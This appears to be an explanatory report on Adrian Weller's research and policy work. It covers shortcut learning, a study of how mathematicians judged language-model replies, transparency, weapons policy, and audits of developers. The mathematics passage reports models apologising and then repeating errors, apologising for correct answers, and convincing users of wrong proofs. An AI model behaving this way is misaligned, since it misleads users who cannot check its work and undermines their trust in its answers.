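Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, proposed a training method that weakens such patterns:

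1. Train a small, weak model on the data. It will mostly learn the shortcuts, so the examples it gets right probably fit a shortcut and those it gets wrong probably contradict one. The researchers call these majority and minority examples.
2. For each majority example, pick a random minority example with the same correct answer.
3. Blend the main model's internal representations of the two. The minority example gets a random weight between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always counts for at least half.
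4. Train the main model to give the shared answer from the blend. Leave minority examples as they are.

For instance, the method blends two "yes" pairs, one with many shared words and one with few. The answer is still correct, but the number of shared words becomes a weaker clue, so the model has to find something that both pairs have in common. After training, the model runs without blending.

The main experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018. The table compares the new method with ordinary training and with GroupDRO, the strongest earlier method overall, which requires the examples to have group labels in advance. The first two rows show averages over three sentence-pair tasks, and the last two show averages over two tasks that involve classifying social media posts and comments.

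| Accuracy on | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs like the training data | 87.8% | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| Sentence pairs where the shortcut fails | 50.7% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| All posts and comments | 83.2% | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| Posts and comments from minority groups of examples | 49.6% | 63.4% | 67.6% |

The method greatly improves accuracy on cases where shortcuts fail and reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. On one task, it lengthened training only from four hours to five. Accuracy on the hard cases is still modest. In judging whether two questions mean the same thing, it rose from 33.8% to 56.9%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

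In another experiment, the researchers made 5% of the training labels wrong. The score from ordinary training then fell from 84.9% to 41.8% on one task, while the new method reached 64.8%. This result is harder to interpret because the effect is surprisingly large for so few errors, and other researchers should reproduce it before anyone relies on it.

Korakakis and colleagues found similar gains of 5 to 7 points in larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters. All of these models are old and small by 2026 standards, and all the tests were in English. The method also needs some training examples that contradict the shortcut. If every scan in the tumour detector's training data came from the same scanner, there would be no images from other scanners to blend in, and someone would have to collect them first.

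### How mathematicians used language models

In *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people use language models. Developers usually test these models on fixed questions with known answers, which reveals little about whether a model helps someone who asks follow-up questions, misunderstands a reply or tries to correct a mistake.

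The researchers built a website called CheckMate and chose 54 undergraduate-level theorems, nine from each of six areas of mathematics. Participants ranged from undergraduates to professors. Each chose an area and tried to prove three theorems, each with the help of a different model: InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4. They did not know which model they were using and could exchange up to 20 messages with it. Afterwards they rated every reply from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and for helpfulness, then ranked the models. The study collected 25 entries containing 261 interactions. Because the website did not record identities, some people may have taken part more than once.

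Participants generally preferred GPT-4. The study's results on what models can do are out of date, because these systems date from 2023 or earlier and AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, but its results on how people judged the replies are less dated.

Ratings for correctness and helpfulness mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be a perfect match). They came apart in two ways:

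- **Wrong but helpful.** One reply scored 2 for correctness, meaning that it contained several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness. It set out the structure of a correct proof and named the theorem the participant needed.
- **Correct but unhelpful.** Some replies scored 6 for correctness and only 3 for helpfulness, for example because they were far too long.

More worryingly, some participants who had doubted they could solve a problem alone rated a wrong reply as completely correct. The correctness scores therefore partly measure how convincing a reply was. This may also have inflated the correlation, since the same person could give a persuasive mistake high marks on both scales. Collins and colleagues recommend that outside experts check the conversations as well.

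Corrections often failed too. When a participant pointed out an error, the model might apologise and then repeat the error, sometimes several times, until the person gave up. In a separate case study, GPT-4 apologised when an expert asked how sure it was, although its answer was right. Users therefore couldn't tell from an apology whether an answer was wrong.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but users who can't check a proof still can't spot the remaining ones. Prison staff who oversee the security categorisation tool face the same difficulty. The sample is too small to show how common such errors of judgement are, and participants who already knew a proof had to imagine what help they would have wanted if they hadn't known it.

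### From correcting models to working with them

In the concept models of 2022, people's only role was to correct the model's entries. The research on uncertainty then examined how well people do this, while participants in the mathematics study could use a model however they liked. Two later papers, both with Katherine Collins as first author, start from how people think.

*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, adapts the title of a well-known earlier paper, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). In that paper, Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that machines should build causal models of the world, as people do, instead of only recognising patterns. Replacing "like" with "with" changes the goal from imitating people to collaborating with them. Weller acknowledges the fellowship grant in the 2024 paper.

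The second paper is about how people approach a problem they have never seen. It grew out of *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (Zhang, Collins and colleagues, 2024), which used variations on games where players try to get several pieces in a row. Participants considered the rules for about a minute, without playing, and judged how fair and how fun each game would be. A computer model could reproduce their judgements by simulating parts of a few games while barely looking ahead to later moves.

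*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026, extended this to 121 games and three kinds of task: judging games before playing them, choosing moves in a first game, and predicting what other players would do. The paper explains the results with a model called the "Intuitive Gamer", which again relies on quick, shallow simulation. It suggests applying this to AI systems that can judge whether a problem is worth thinking about, as well as how to solve it.

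The games study is not closely related to the applications promised in 2020, and it is unconfirmed whether the paper mentions the grant. Its connection to trustworthy AI is plausible but indirect. A system that can anticipate what a person will consider or overlook could help where the person is likely to go wrong, but the experiments do not test such a system. The group has since begun to compare machines in the same area, and Weller's publication list for 2026 includes a conference paper on how language models evaluate games.

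## Weller's policy roles and arguments

Weller has advised a government unit, a United Nations agency and a parliamentary committee. None of these roles gave him the power to make rules, and two began before UKRI announced the fellowship in November 2020.

### Advisory and leadership posts

Weller's first policy role was with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body. He joined its original board, whose members had a two-year term from 26 November 2018, according to Diversity UK's *New board for Centre for Data Ethics*. WiredGov's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation board announced* says the board was to advise ministers on what safe and ethical uses of data and AI would require. When the CDEI announced a new advisory board in September 2021, Weller was among its technical specialists. By then the CDEI's work had moved towards helping organisations test ways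 of governing AI, as its *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) explains. The CDEI was part of a government department, not a regulator, so companies did not have to follow its advice. Its *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) credits the board with an important role, though here the CDEI was assessing its own advisers. Weller has since left the board.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, set up its expert group on AI ethics in March 2020, eight months before the fellowship. According to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*, the group had 24 specialists with a 24-month term. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished a first version within about six weeks. The group's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) followed that September.

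Governments then decided the final wording. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that about 300 people, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, negotiated from the draft prepared by Weller and 23 other experts. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 24 November 2021, and UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence* calls it the first global standard-setting instrument on the subject. A UNESCO recommendation asks governments to act but does not bind them.

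Two other roles began after the fellowship. In 2021 and 2022, according to his University of Cambridge page, Weller helped organise workshops on data protection, AI and fairness that the Alan Turing Institute held with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO enforces UK data protection law and can fine organisations that break it. In March 2023 it clarified what the law requires on fairness in AI. *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) attributes the clarification to requests from UK industry, and no evidence links it to the workshops.

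Weller also sits on the board of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). CDAC Network, an affiliate, says a steering committee led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell began planning the association in May 2024 to give civil society a global voice on AI. It became a registered non-profit that November, so Weller probably joined the board in late 2024 or later. The association can campaign and convene people, but it has no authority over AI developers.

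His main leadership post is at the Alan Turing Institute, where he was Programme Director for AI and later became head of Safe and Ethical AI. His own page still listed the second title on 15 July 2026, and an undated University of Cambridge profile also lists it. It is unconfirmed whether he still holds the post in December 2026, and he may not, because UKRI has reviewed the institute and wants it to concentrate on national resilience, security and defence. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* set September 2026 as the deadline for a plan under a new chief executive, and that plan could have changed or ended existing programmes.

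### Advising the Lords on autonomous weapons

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. It published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. In a later debate, the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, thanked its "invaluable" specialist advisers, Weller and Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

A specialist adviser helps committee members understand technical evidence, but only the members decide what to recommend, so the committee's conclusions are not evidence of Weller's own views. The table lists the committee's four main recommendations, from UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, alongside the government's February 2024 responses.

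| Recommendation | Government's answer |
|---|---|
| Adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Lead efforts towards an international agreement, including a ban on AI in nuclear command | Existing humanitarian law is enough; humans will keep political control of nuclear weapons, but AI may still have a role |
| Ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life | Agreed, with the form of control depending on the situation |
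| Reform procurement to suit AI | Agreed to examine suppliers' offers more closely, but gave little detail |

The committee and the government disagreed most sharply over how to define a fully autonomous weapon. The committee proposed to call a weapon fully autonomous if, once switched on, it can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. It argued that Britain can't make policy or negotiate properly without such a definition. Ministers replied in the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that others would treat any official definition as the first step towards a ban. They also objected that the committee's wording would cover weapons that could act alone even if their commanders never let them. These objections are reasons to fear how others might use a definition, but they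 don't show that a good one is impossible.

The ministry said that a high-speed air defence system might need more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. This is reasonable, but it does not specify a minimum level of human control.

Lord Lisvane gave the government's reply "two cheers". Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* were harsher, saying it merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen. The committee's members did not fully agree with each other. Lord Hamilton, who had signed the report, told the Lords he was certain nothing would come of efforts to tighten humanitarian law. Lord Houghton feared too much caution would hold back a poorly funded military.

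### When transparency does harm

In *Challenges for Transparency* (2017), later retitled *Transparency: Motivations and Challenges*, Weller argued that people call for transparency without saying who should learn what, or why. The paper predates the fellowship and acknowledges other grants.

Weller lists eight purposes that transparency can serve. A developer wants to find faults, for instance, while a defendant wants to know why a court reached a decision and whether to challenge it. After a crash, an investigator needs a detailed record of what a driverless car did. Weller considers six of the eight broadly good for society, provided the explanation is faithful, meaning that it conveys how the system works and hides nothing important. In the other two, a company explains itself to customers for its own benefit, so that they keep using its service or buy something.

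A study from 1978 shows why this matters. Researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier, using one of three requests:

| Request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No reason given | 60% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% |

The second reason contains no information, since everyone in the queue had to make copies, yet it worked as well as the real one. A company could calm its customers with equally uninformative explanations.

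Even accurate information can do harm when many people act on it. Weller illustrates this with a traffic problem from the mathematician Frank Kelly. Six cars must cross a town by either of two routes, each with a narrow stretch and a wide one. A narrow stretch takes 10 minutes for every car on it, and a wide one takes 50 minutes plus one minute for every car on it. Three cars take each route, so each journey lasts (10 × 3) + 50 + 3 = 83 minutes.

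A link road lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. The link takes 10 minutes plus one minute per car, and roadworks add 30 minutes on half of all days. Drivers who don't know whether there are roadworks expect the link to take at least 25 minutes. Each narrow stretch takes 30 minutes, so they expect the whole trip to take at least 85 minutes and stay on the old routes, which take 83.

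If an app tells everyone when the link is clear, then on clear days two cars take each old route and two take the link. Four cars then use each narrow stretch, and every journey takes (10 × 4) + 50 + 2 = 92 minutes. On days with roadworks, journeys still take 83 minutes. The average rises to 87.5 minutes, so accurate information makes every driver worse off.

Weller concludes that transparency is often a means to something else, such as safety or fairness. If driverless cars passed demanding tests, like those for aircraft autopilots, and hardly ever crashed, it might make sense to allow them before anyone fully understood them.

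However, tests cover only the conditions that the testers thought of. Weller's paper mentions a model that reliably told wolves from huskies in tests because it looked for snow in the background. Its good test score hid the problem until an explanation exposed it. The traffic example is also a poor guide to oversight. Drivers cause congestion when they all act on the same information, but a regulator who inspects a bail tool doesn't create a similar problem. Weller's examples justify care over who gets which information, but not a company withholding it from everyone.

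Other critics doubt the explanations themselves. In a report by The Next Web (2020), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that explaining an opaque model's decisions afterwards can be dangerous. She prefers models that people can understand directly. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues similarly argued that the benefits of explainable AI "are not what they appear". Weller's requirement that explanations be faithful partly answers this objection, but he describes testing for faithfulness as an unsolved problem.

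### Making governments state their aims

Explanations can also cause difficulty for the government that uses a model. Weller and Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, published *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges* in *Science* in June 2020, five months before UKRI announced the fellowship. Coyle and Weller (2020) argued that some of the hardest problems in explaining a model are not technical. Their central point is that a machine learning system needs an explicit objective, and writing one down may expose choices that policymakers had left vague.

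Bail gives a simple illustration. A law may tell judges to balance public safety against a defendant's liberty without saying how much each counts. A program can't follow that instruction. Let D be the harm of detaining someone, H the harm of a crime they commit if released, and p the chance that they commit one. A program that minimises expected harm detains anyone for whom

p × H > D, or p > D/H.

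If a crime counts as five times as harmful as a detention, the program detains people whose risk of committing a crime is above 20%. If it counts as twice as harmful, the cut-off is 50%. An honest explanation of any decision has to include that ratio, and the public can then ask who chose it.

The best reply is that vagueness is often useful. People who disagree about the ratio can still vote for the same vague law, and judges can adapt it to unforeseen cases. A department that has to state an aim may also choose one that is easy to measure, such as fewer arrests, over its real one. Coyle conceded part of this a few months later in *The Tensions Between Explainable AI and Good Public Policy* (2020). According to a summary by the research organisation FinRegLab, it says that law can't be reduced to clear goals for an algorithm, and that better explanations are necessary but not sufficient.

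This is a strong argument against giving some decisions to a program, but a weaker one for keeping the program's aims vague, because any bail tool that recommends detention has a cut-off, and the supplier will choose it if the government does not.

### How outsiders could check developers

By 2019, more than 80 organisations had published principles for ethical AI, but outsiders had few ways to check whether developers followed them. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) proposed seven remedies. Weller was one of its twelve authors. The article updated *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by 59 people. The first four remedies in the table improve developers' own practices, and the last three give outsiders a reason to investigate.

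| Mechanism | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams | Experts attack a system to find its weaknesses | Most work inside large companies or governments and rarely share results |
| Audit trails | Developers record their data sources and risk assessments | Most uses of AI lack a common standard |
| Interpretability | Developers show why a system gave an output | A developer can offer a misleading explanation |
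| Privacy-preserving methods | Developers train models without exposing personal data | Training can become slower or harder |
| Outside audits | An auditor sees confidential material and reports whether claims are true | The auditor must be trustworthy, and failure must have consequences |
| Bounties | Developers pay outsiders who find bias or safety flaws | Developers may do less checking themselves |
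| Incident sharing | Developers report harm, anonymously if necessary | Each company fears for its reputation if rivals stay silent |

Some of this has happened. Twitter ran a bounty for finding bias in its image-cropping software in July 2021, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) cites later ones from the US Department of Defense and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Weller has since worked on the technical side of auditing, including a 2023 method that lets a company prove it trained a model fairly while keeping the model and data confidential.

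The proposals' main weakness is that a developer with something to hide can decline most of them. Avin and colleagues accept that audits build trust only if failure has consequences, and they mostly leave developers' motives out of scope. A careless company could also adopt the cheapest measures and advertise them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) calls this "transparency-washing", an illusion of progress that helps a company avoid closer scrutiny. Two of the twelve authors worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in how others would check it. The proposals are much stronger as legal duties, and Avin and colleagues do say that governments could make incident reporting compulsory. They also note that the EU's proposed AI law included outside auditors.

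Weller's acknowledgement names a Turing AI Fellowship but gives the grant number as EP/V025379/1, which differs by one digit from the fellowship's number, EP/V025279/1. This is almost certainly a misprint, so the article probably belongs with the fellowship's acknowledged outputs, although it fails the strict test.

### The certification pilot in finance

Four years later, Weller helped to study one kind of outside check in practice. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) reported on a pilot in the financial industry. In this kind of certification, an assessor judges a system against a list of requirements, without the kind of mathematical guarantee that Wicker and colleagues developed for fairness.

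The pilot appears to be one that the RAI Institute, a non-profit that certifies AI systems and is separate from RAI UK, ran with the Canadian bank ATB Financial. The institute's scheme assesses a particular use of AI instead of a whole company or a general-purpose model. Its requirements depend on the industry, the system's function and the local law, so a lending model and a hospital's diagnostic tool would face different ones. A third organisation, Fairly AI, helped test the requirements that needed extra expertise.

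The RAI Institute says the pilot achieved both of its main objectives, one of which was to validate the scheme under real conditions, but the institute was judging its own product. It chose ATB because the bank was already advanced in responsible AI, a practice the institute had helped it build. The pilot could show that the procedure works with a willing and well-prepared company, but it was a poor test of whether the scheme would catch a bad system. Testing that would require an assessor with no ties to the company to examine systems with known faults and report how many it found. The assessors' findings on ATB's system are unconfirmed, as is any effect of certification on the bank's customers.

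The CDEI had also concluded, in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), that good certification schemes are transparent, draw on many points of view and keep monitoring what they have certified. A single pilot can't establish ongoing monitoring, because a model may change after the assessors leave.

### Existential safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, includes Weller in its profiles of researchers. In his profile, *Adrian Weller*, he says he cares about "AI existential safety", the effort to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, because he is passionate about making the development and use of AI safe and ethical. As examples of relevant research, he mentions attending the institute's workshops in Puerto Rico and Asilomar, organising others, and writing papers on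 trustworthy machine learning.

Weller's short answer shows that he sees his work on trustworthy machine learning as relevant to existential safety, but it contains no argument to assess. He does not say how likely such a disaster is, how it might happen or which of his papers would help to prevent it.

The grant's public description is narrower, listing unfair bias and new vulnerabilities as the risks, and courts and hospitals as the places where they matter. It does not mention extinction or loss of human control, though research on robustness could help with those risks too, since a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions is dangerous at any scale. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a 2023 conference paper that Weller co-wrote, comes closer to those concerns because it deals with systems that pursue goals with little human direction. It is unconfirmed whether the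 fellowship supported the paper.
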